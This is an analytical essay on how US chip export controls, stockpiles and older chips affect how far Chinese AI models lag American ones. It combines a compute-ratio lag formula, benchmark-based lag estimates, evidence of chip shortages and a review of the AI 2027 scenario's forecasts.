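The lag depends more on the growth rate than on the number of chips. At g = 24, it differs by about four months between the two ends of ChinaTalk's wide range, while leaving out algorithmic progress adds nearly nine months. Sixfold is also only one possible figure for algorithmic progress. Research cited by Pilz and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. That 2.5-fold gain per year would make the lag a little over nine months.

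Because the lag depends on the logarithm of R, even large numbers of chips change it little. At g = 24, every doubling of R adds 2.6 months, whether from 2 to 4 or from 20 to 40. Adding the three million H200s in McGuire's export scenario for 2026 to the stock of 2.8 million would shorten the lag by less than three months.

How much a rival's lag shrinks depends on the percentage by which its own stock grows. One million H200s, counted as one million H100e, increase China's stock by 36%, which shortens its lag by about five weeks regardless of how much the leader has. The lag shrinks more if making those chips leaves the leader with fewer of its own. If the leader loses 1.7 H100e for each one China gains, as IFP estimates, the lag would fall to 5.3 months instead of 5.7.

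### What stockpiles and older chips were worth in months

The same calculation can roughly estimate how much the chips China already has shorten the lag. The next table shows how much longer the lag would have been if each group of chips were missing from China's total at the end of 2025.

| Chips removed | H100e | Added lag if g = 24 | Added lag if g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rush before the H20 ban | 20,000 | 1 day | 2 days |
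| All weakened chips bought legally | 400,000 | 0.6 months | 1.3 months |
| Huawei's chips, mostly made from stockpiled parts | 700,000 | 1.1 months | 2.5 months |
| The last two groups together | 1.1 million | 1.9 months | 4.3 months |

These figures are more likely too high than too low, because a country that lost one supply of chips would try to replace it. However, the arithmetic measure undervalues the H20 for inference.

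Even so, the rush to buy finished H20s, which drew heavy press coverage, gained China about a day (first row), while the dies and memory that Huawei collected more quietly gained it at least a month (third row).

### Countries don't train models, companies do

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that all of a country's chips act as a single developer's supply. OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, while China had a total of 2.8 million. If national totals alone determined who led, China would have been ahead of OpenAI.

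It wasn't, largely because China's chips belong to many owners. Blablová and Rahman (2025) wrote that dozens of Chinese developers shared the supply, in what state media called a "Hundred Model War". Many of the chips also run existing products. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated that only about a fifth of the AI compute China used in late 2024 went to developing advanced general-purpose AI.

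American compute is also spread across organizations. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five American developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The right value of R therefore depends on which competitors are being compared.

| Comparison | Leader, H100e | Rival, H100e | R | Lag if g = 24 |
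|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else and China | 17.2 million | 2.8 million | 6.1 | 6.9 months |
| OpenAI and a developer with 1% of world compute | 1.74 million | 200,000 | 8.7 | 8.2 months |
| OpenAI and half of China's compute, pooled | 1.74 million | 1.4 million | 1.2 | 0.8 months |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger, two single sites | 1.2 million | 81,000 | 14 | 10 months |

The 1% in the second row is roughly DeepSeek's share, according to *Why America Wins*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. On these numbers, pooling half of China's compute in one project would cut the lag by more than seven months, far more than a million extra H200s would.

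In practice the gain would be smaller. More than a third of China's compute is rented chips in other countries, and the rest is a mix of Nvidia and Huawei hardware that doesn't link together easily. Chinese developers have had good reason to keep their best chips for training. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware.

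We can check the formula against the last row. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a 14-fold gap is 3.8 doublings, or about 27 months. Google had the largest site in August 2024, with about 80,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates almost the same number for Huawei's Horinger site in November 2026, 27 months later. However, a model trained at Horinger may be less than 27 months behind, because today's algorithms get far more out of the same hardware.

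American companies offer another check on the formula. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.1 times as much compute as Google DeepMind and about 1.5 times as much as Anthropic. The formula converts those ratios into lags of about 0.4 and 1.4 months. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the lead between the top American companies at zero to two months. Both lags fall within that range, but better research or a lucky decision can easily reverse gaps this small, so the formula is a poor guide to which company is ahead.

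### Secret algorithms

The formula also assumes that both sides have the same algorithms. Pilz and colleagues point out that leading developers have become much less willing to publish theirs. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in detail in 2019, but revealed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

Secrecy is easy to add. Suppose algorithms improve by a factor of a each year and the rival learns of each improvement d years late. By the time the rival catches up, its algorithms have had d fewer years to improve, and the lag becomes:

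L = (ln R + d × ln a) ÷ ln g

With sixfold algorithmic progress, each month of secrecy adds a little over half a month to the lag. If Chinese developers learned of every algorithmic advance six months late, the lag would grow from seven months to about ten. That increase is three times as large as the reduction from a million H200s.

The AI Futures Project doubts that anyone can keep such secrets for long. Researchers take what they know to new employers, and a competitor can learn a lot just by using a finished model. Strict security would slow the leader's work, because many researchers would leave if they had to live on a guarded base without their phones. The group also thinks that America is probably ahead where there is a gap in algorithms, though Chinese inventions also spread to America.

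### Copying a finished model

A rival can also skip some of the work through distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. This takes less compute than developing the same abilities independently. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs have stayed close to American ones only because of their talent, their use of loopholes in the export controls and "large-scale distillation attacks". Anthropic competes with these labs and supports tighter controls, so it has an interest in promoting this explanation.

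If distillation makes a rival's compute go twice as far, that has the same effect as halving R, which shortens the lag by 2.6 months at g = 24. But the rival can't start distilling a model until it has access to it. If the leader uses its best model privately for several months before selling access, the rival has to wait at least that long.

With open weights, a rival doesn't even need to train the model. When a company publishes a model's internal numbers, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023, anyone with enough chips can run it. Someone who steals those numbers can run it too, given enough chips. In either case, the lag for that model barely depends on R.

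Older chips are especially useful to a country that copies AI models. Chips like the H20 can run the copied model, which frees the country's scarcer training chips for other work. The country still needs enough computing power to serve millions of users and to run the experiments that lead to the next model.

### When AI speeds up AI research

A fixed growth rate becomes unrealistic once AI systems do much of the research. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the leading company's own models make its algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026.

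If both sides had this advantage, algorithms would improve about 15-fold a year instead of sixfold, g would rise to 59, and the lag would fall from 6.9 to 5.3 months. The rival would be no better off, because each month of delay would represent much more progress. A lag in months can shrink even while the difference between two countries' best models grows.

If the leader alone had the advantage and kept the resulting algorithms secret, the lag would grow to about 8 months after one year and 10.6 months after two, even if the ratio of chips never changed.

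Chips would probably still limit how fast such research could go. The AI Futures Project modelled a company with 1,000 times as many researchers, all as good as the best humans, and found that progress became only 25 times faster because they had to wait for compute to test their ideas. Dean expected a leading developer to devote 35% of its compute to experiments by the end of 2027, up from 4% in 2024. If that is right, a shortage of chips slows a country's progress on algorithms as well as its training runs, and the simple formula understates the resulting delay.

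The group uses the same result to argue that China can't make up for its chip disadvantage with a larger workforce. Having two to four times as much research talent would help China little, because even a thousandfold increase speeds progress only 25-fold.

### Why the benefit of a stockpile fades

A single delivery of chips has its greatest effect on the lag when it arrives. After that the country's other chips multiply while the delivery stays the same size, so it becomes a smaller share of the total. If the rest of the stock is K when the chips arrive and grows by a factor of c each year, a stockpile of size S saves this many years of lag after t years:

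ln(1 + S ÷ (K × c^t)) ÷ ln g

The table compares a single delivery with two kinds of continuing supply. It uses S = 1 million H100e, K = 2.8 million, c = 4 and g = 24.

| Extra supply | Saved at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million H100e, once | 1.2 months | 0.3 months | 0.1 months |
| One million H100e every year | 1.2 months | 0.6 months | 0.2 months |
| Enough to keep the stock 36% larger | 1.2 months | 1.2 months | 1.2 months |

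A steady flow of older chips therefore helps for longer than a stockpile, but the time it saves still shrinks if the flow stays the same size. To keep saving the same time, the extra chips would have to total 4 million H100e after one year and 16 million after two. Better chips could provide part of that growth if the legal limit rose with the technology. If the limit stayed fixed at the H200, buyers would have to quadruple their total number of extra chips about every year, which is hard to imagine.

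China's chip stock has been growing less than fourfold a year. At the 1.6-fold rate estimated for 2026, a one-time stockpile of a million chips would still shorten the lag by about half a month after two years. But the stockpile's benefit fades this slowly only when few other chips are arriving, and in that case the overall lag is growing.

Releasing the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would shorten China's lag by about two weeks at the end of 2026, when China would have perhaps 4.6 million H100e.

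Some benefits of a stockpile last even after its chips become a small share of total computing power. A developer keeps any model it trains and anything it learns along the way, so a stockpile is worth most to a country that uses it quickly. The AI Futures Project attributes DeepSeek's success to a large purchase of chips just before the controls took effect, and DeepSeek's engineers still know how to build its models.

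### Why controls take time to work

Export controls act slowly because a ban leaves existing chips in place, so R doesn't change on the day the ban begins. Suppose the rival never gets another chip after that, while the leader's compute keeps growing fourfold and both sides use the same algorithms.

| Time since the ban | R | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 6.9 months |
| 6 months | 12 | 9.5 months |
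| 1 year | 25 | 12 months |
| 2 years | 98 | 17 months |

Even a complete cut-off adds only about five months of lag per year, because better algorithms keep making the old chips more productive. Real controls let some chips through, so they add less. China's share of world compute may have fallen from 14% to between 11% and 13% during 2026. On the same assumptions, that would lengthen the lag from about seven months to between seven and eight.

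Other delays come before a computing gap affects finished models. Buyers must first install the chips. This took the American cloud company CoreWeave about three months in May 2025, though it later cut the time to weeks. Assuming a one-quarter delay, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were in operation. Developers then need months more for experiments, training and testing, so a ban may take a year or longer to affect the models the public sees.

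Stockpiled parts postpone the effect further. Huawei was still using foreign memory in 2026, more than a year after the United States restricted it. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 without that memory.

The table also shows how much the widening of the gap depends on the leader's own growth. If the leader's compute had stopped growing on the day of the ban, R would have stayed at 6.1. The ban would have kept the rival from closing the gap in chips, but it wouldn't have widened it. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the American think tank CSIS, likewise calls the controls half of a strategy, with the expansion of American computing power as the other half.

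### How the AI 2027 scenario has held up

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, forecast most of these quantities. In its scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, made up of smuggled banned chips, older chips it has bought, and domestic chips about three years behind the best. China's leading developer, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind the American leader, OpenBrain. A 12% share makes R about 7.3, and the formula then gives a lag of 7.5 months, close to the scenario's six.

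The AI Futures Project took a different approach and considered how concentrated each country's compute would be. It expected Beijing to begin merging China's AI research in 2026 and to gather 10% of the world's compute in one project, while the largest American project would have 15% to 20%. It therefore forecast a lag of only three to six months, despite an American advantage of five to one in total compute.

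With the same algorithms, a ratio of 1.5 or 2 would produce a lag of only 1.5 to 2.6 months. There are reasons to expect a longer lag in the scenario, where China needs more chips for the same work, has trouble connecting different types of chips, and has weaker models to help with its research.

Several of the numbers have proved fairly accurate. The estimates in the right-hand column come from the sources already described, and the mid-2026 figures are interpolated.

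| Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|
| 18 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2025 | About 20 million |
| 3 million H100e in China in mid-2026 | About 2.6 million |
| 450,000 H100e smuggled in the year to mid-2026 | 480,000 in 2025 |
| 2 million Huawei 910Cs in that year, worth 800,000 H100e | About 1.15 million Ascends of all kinds, worth 700,000 |
| 1 million older or weaker chips bought legally, worth 250,000 H100e | Very few |

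The Huawei forecast was close because two errors offset each other. Its chip count was far too high, but its value for each 910C, 0.4 H100e, was about half what the chip's specifications imply.

The scenario was wrong about legal purchases. It projected that chips such as the H20 would supply a sixth of the computing power China added that year. But the US government banned the H20 within a week of the scenario's publication, and after it allowed sales again, the Chinese government held back imports.

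The merger has not come close to the scenario's schedule, which had nearly half of China's AI compute working for a single group by mid-2026 and over 80% of new chips going to one site. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were still placing their own orders late in the year. Concentrating compute greatly shortens the lag, so the lack of concentration removes the scenario's main reason for expecting China to stay so close.

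Yet China seems to have stayed fairly close. In May 2026 Epoch AI described open-weight models such as DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality", which is compatible with a lag of around six months. Distillation, shared algorithms and rented chips may have provided some of the gains expected from a merger. The scenario's count of 3 million H100e covered only chips inside China, although Dean assumed in the supplement that Chinese companies used about half of the compute in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

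Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its 2025 predictions and found that compute had grown mostly as expected, but its measures of AI progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the scenario's period of explosive progress would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of falling within 2027. The group also expected training compute and human labour to grow more slowly, and adjusting for this moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

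Such a delay helps China, by the group's argument. The group expected China to produce significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stayed mediocre, and in the late 2030s if the United States tightened controls on equipment and components. It thought a slight American lead in 2027 could shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if enforcement was weak.

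## How far Chinese models lag and how much the controls explain

In 2026 the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by six weeks to eight months, depending on who measured and how. The compute formula's estimate of seven months falls within that range, but the range is too wide to show that chips cause the lag. Delayed models, rationed services and Chinese developers' statements about their chip supply are more direct evidence.

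### How test scores become months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tests Chinese models against American ones. Its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the American frontier. The nine tests covered hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

Averaging the percentage scores would treat easy and hard questions alike, so CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model a capability, θ, and each question a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is:

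p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that a 400-point increase in capability means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, it should succeed about 93% of the time.

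To convert this into months, CAISI looks for when American models were at DeepSeek V4's level. The closest match is GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. If GPT-5 also scores around 800, the American frontier rose by nearly 60 points a month over those eight months. At that rate, DeepSeek V4's 28-point margin of error equals only about half a month of progress.

The choice of tests matters far more. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 was level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that developers can't have practised on because the questions are not public.

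A second evaluation shows that even a careful estimate of the lag is fragile. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. That six-month lag is shorter than the earlier estimate for DeepSeek V4, although GLM-5.2 scored within about two percentage points of DeepSeek V4 on seven of the eight tests that both models took. A later model that is barely stronger should have a longer lag. One likely reason for the difference is that the second evaluation left out abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 had scored 46% and GPT-5.5 79%.

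### Why other measures give shorter lags

Epoch AI combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a method much like CAISI's. It reports that Chinese models have trailed on this index by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a different index, which usually gives shorter lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the blogger yaroslavvb, converts its scores into months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), does the same and also calculates the lag on the ECI. The most recent figure is from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which on 3 December put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, 93 days behind the best closed models.

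| Model | Measure | Source | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests | CAISI | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis | yaroslavvb | 2.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's tests | CAISI | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis | yaroslavvb | 3.4 |
| Kimi K3 | ECI | scaling01 | 4.4–5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis | scaling01 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis | Raschka | 3.1 |

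The same model can thus be two or eight months behind, depending on the measure. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese models are good at both. The index is a fair guide to everyday usefulness but a poorer guide to general ability.

Public tests also understate how far the Chinese models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found that open models trailed by four to six months on the public tests but eight to ten months on the private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, and the test's questions can leak into the model's training data.

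Some news reports give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. These figures are hard to interpret because a percentage gap shrinks whenever both sides approach full marks. On CAISI's three mathematics tests and one of its science tests, DeepSeek V4 averages 95% and GPT-5.5 averages 98%, but on the hacking, abstract reasoning and unpublished software tests they average 41% and 76%.

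Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, performs unevenly across tasks. It ranked first in a web page design contest, according to Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. But in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American institutes, it took full control of the target program in none of the 41 hacking tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

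Several of these measures compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons are similar because Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, but they aren't identical. For example, Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind on Raschka's count, nearly twice as far as the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Models that outsiders can't test

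Most of these lags are measured from the day a model goes on sale, but American developers sometimes use their best models for months before that. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, and the public got a model of similar strength, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. A lag measured from the June release leaves out at least three and a half months of internal use.

Tang Jie, chief scientist of Z.ai, has warned that the gap "may in fact be widening" for this reason, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. His company would benefit if people believed the gap was narrowing, so his warning deserves some weight. Chinese developers presumably have unreleased models too, but they have published many of their strongest ones.

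One way around the problem is to ask when Chinese models will match the best American model known to exist. On current trends, scaling01 expects them to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a range of about nine to 14 months. The same trend lines give a backward-looking lag of only six months for Kimi K3. The 11-month figure is a forecast and could easily be wrong, but it is closer to what a policymaker wants to know.

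### Signs of a chip shortage

If compute is the main thing holding Chinese developers back, the lag should grow as China's share of the world's compute falls. Chinese developers should also have to delay or shrink their largest models, and ration services when demand rises.

The lag hasn't visibly grown. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. 4o4-ai quotes Lambert as finding it "surprising" that closed models had not pulled further ahead despite having more compute.

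This is the best evidence against the compute explanation, but it is weaker than it looks. The lag formula implies that the fall in China's share of world compute during 2026 should have added less than a month to the lag. The measures of the lag could not detect a change that small, because they differ by almost six months for the same model.

Developers' plans give clearer signs of a shortage. Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In that case, Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) summarizes a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive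 in developing Kimi K3.

Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, with roughly three trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). It missed that date, and the new rule on rented chips could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, it has released GLM-5.4, which builds on an older model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters.

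The missed date is weak evidence of the rental rule's impact, since the rule took effect only on 19 November. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' improved defences against distillation. Z.ai has also continued to make progress, releasing GLM-5.2 in June, GLM-5.3 in August (as NIST notes) and GLM-5.4 in November.

Moonshot also suspended new subscriptions because it was short of compute, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*. Any company with a suddenly popular product can run out of capacity, but adding more is easier for a company that can buy chips freely.

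These accounts come mostly from anonymous insiders, and it is less embarrassing to blame a late model on a chip shortage than on poor research. The tripling of unofficial H200 prices is stronger evidence of a shortage.

The prediction about smaller models has held up less well. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4 and more than any earlier open-weight model. Moonshot evidently got enough chips to train one very large model. The chip shortage seems to limit how often a company can train such a model and how many users it can serve afterwards.

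### Money, talent and copied answers

Money limits some Chinese developers more than others. Z.ai's revenue has been doubling each year and reached $105 million in 2025. Even if Z.ai spent all of its 2026 revenue on compute, that would be less than 0.5% of OpenAI's planned $50 billion. Investors, who valued Z.ai at $65 billion in July, could make up some of the difference.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered far more chips than they can get, so money is not their main limit. DeepSeek's chief executive has said the same of his company.

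A shortage of talent explains little. Anthropic calls the talent in Chinese labs "world-class", and Lambert considers Chinese developers extremely good at building models.

Unlike the other factors, distillation explains why the lag is short rather than why it exists. A US official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, also crediting engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

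The same article describes a project that needed little copying. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and ended up with 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. Generating a good answer to a hard problem takes a lot of computing, but a developer only has to do it once and can then reuse the answer.

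Anthropic alleges copying on a much larger scale. It accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). In the same article, Dean Ball of OpenAI doubts that distillation can explain how good Kimi K3 is. OpenAI has complained about distillation too, so Ball had little reason to play it down. Lambert also thinks distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree".

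Kimi K3's weakness at hacking may be a sign that Moonshot trained it on answers copied from American models. American companies block many hacking requests to their public models, so a developer that relied on copied answers would get less training data on hacking than on web design. However, Moonshot may simply have put less effort into training the model to hack.

Z.ai's delay is better evidence that distillation matters, because a company that needed few copied answers would not fall behind schedule when those answers became harder to get. Distillation probably does matter, but less than the US official suggested.

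### What better algorithms change

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

A training run of 10^26 operations is within reach of a large Chinese company. It would take 20,000 H100s about five months at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, and Chinese companies together have access to the equivalent of millions of H100s. So the controls can't be keeping China behind by making a single run of this size impossible.

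They can still slow the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

This would explain why China's lag is fairly short but persistent. Shared algorithms let Chinese developers reproduce last year's American model with far less compute than it first took, while the larger American stock of chips helps American companies find the next improvements first. Algorithmic progress and compute are therefore only partly competing explanations for the lag.

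### How long export controls last

Sceptics doubt that any of this will last. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite Britain's failure to stop its textile machinery from spreading abroad during the Industrial Revolution. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, emigrated to the United States in 1789 and rebuilt the machines largely from memory. Parliament repealed its ban on exporting textile machinery in 1843, when American mills had already been running for half a century.

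Advanced chips are harder to copy than what Slater carried in his head, because no engineer could rebuild a lithography machine from memory. AI algorithms are much closer to Slater's case, and the chip controls don't cover them.

Even the British controls may have caused some delay. Slater's mill in Rhode Island began spinning in 1790, almost 20 years after Richard Arkwright built his first water-powered mill in Derbyshire. No one can say how much of that gap was due to the law and how much to America's shortage of capital and skilled workers.

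A second objection is that scarcity forces Chinese developers to become more efficient. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. Its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher across the tests. GLM-5.4 is another example, if it performs as well as Z.ai says.

An efficiency gain closes the gap only if the leader doesn't use it too. When DeepSeek publishes a better method, American companies can apply it to many more chips. The evidence that Chinese models are more efficient is also mixed. Their low prices may reflect thin profit margins, and according to scaling01, Kimi K3 generally reasons less efficiently than American models.

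Supporters of the controls reply that a delay may be enough. Observatorio Global UDLAP reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, accepts that the controls haven't stopped Chinese AI but argues that they slow its expansion by limiting compute. According to scaling01, the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a lag of six to eight months means the leader's models can handle tasks about three to four times as long.

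Hacking is a good example of how a delay can help. American companies have had models that can take over a browser engine, which Kimi K3 could not do. Software makers can use the time before a Chinese open-weight model catches up to find and fix flaws in their own software. If they don't, they will be as exposed when it does catch up as they would have been without the delay.

### The lag without stockpiled and older chips

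The lag formula estimates that stockpiles and older chips contributed 1.9 months at the end of 2025, or 4.3 months without algorithmic progress. Benchmarks can't measure this contribution directly. Both figures are smaller than the difference between CAISI's and Artificial Analysis's estimates of DeepSeek V4's lag.

If the actual lag was around seven months, Epoch AI's average since 2023, it would have been roughly nine to 11 months without those chips. The true figure could fall outside that range for several reasons.

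Losing access to some chips affects the lag less when Chinese companies can substitute others. When Washington banned the H20 in April 2025, they turned to smuggled and rented chips, and the measured lag did not grow. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of only four months since January 2026. If Chinese companies had never been able to buy H20s or stockpile memory, they would probably have smuggled and rented more chips.

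Moonshot expects the loss of rented chips to delay its releases by six months or more, which is much longer than the same formula predicts for China as a whole. Rented chips made up about 36% of China's compute, so losing them should add a little under two months to the national lag. If each model takes a fixed amount of computing, Moonshot must do at least half of its development on rented chips. A single developer can lose much more time than the national average, and this must have been true of older chips as well, since DeepSeek would have lost far more than two months without its H800s.

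The formula also undervalues the H20 for serving users. Without H20s, companies would have had to either serve users with their training chips, which would have slowed their next models, or turn customers away, as Moonshot did.

By a reasonable estimate, these chips had therefore saved China two months by the end of 2025, or possibly four if substitutes had been hard to find. Losing these chips would probably hurt China more in 2027, because companies short of chips can no longer count on renting them abroad.
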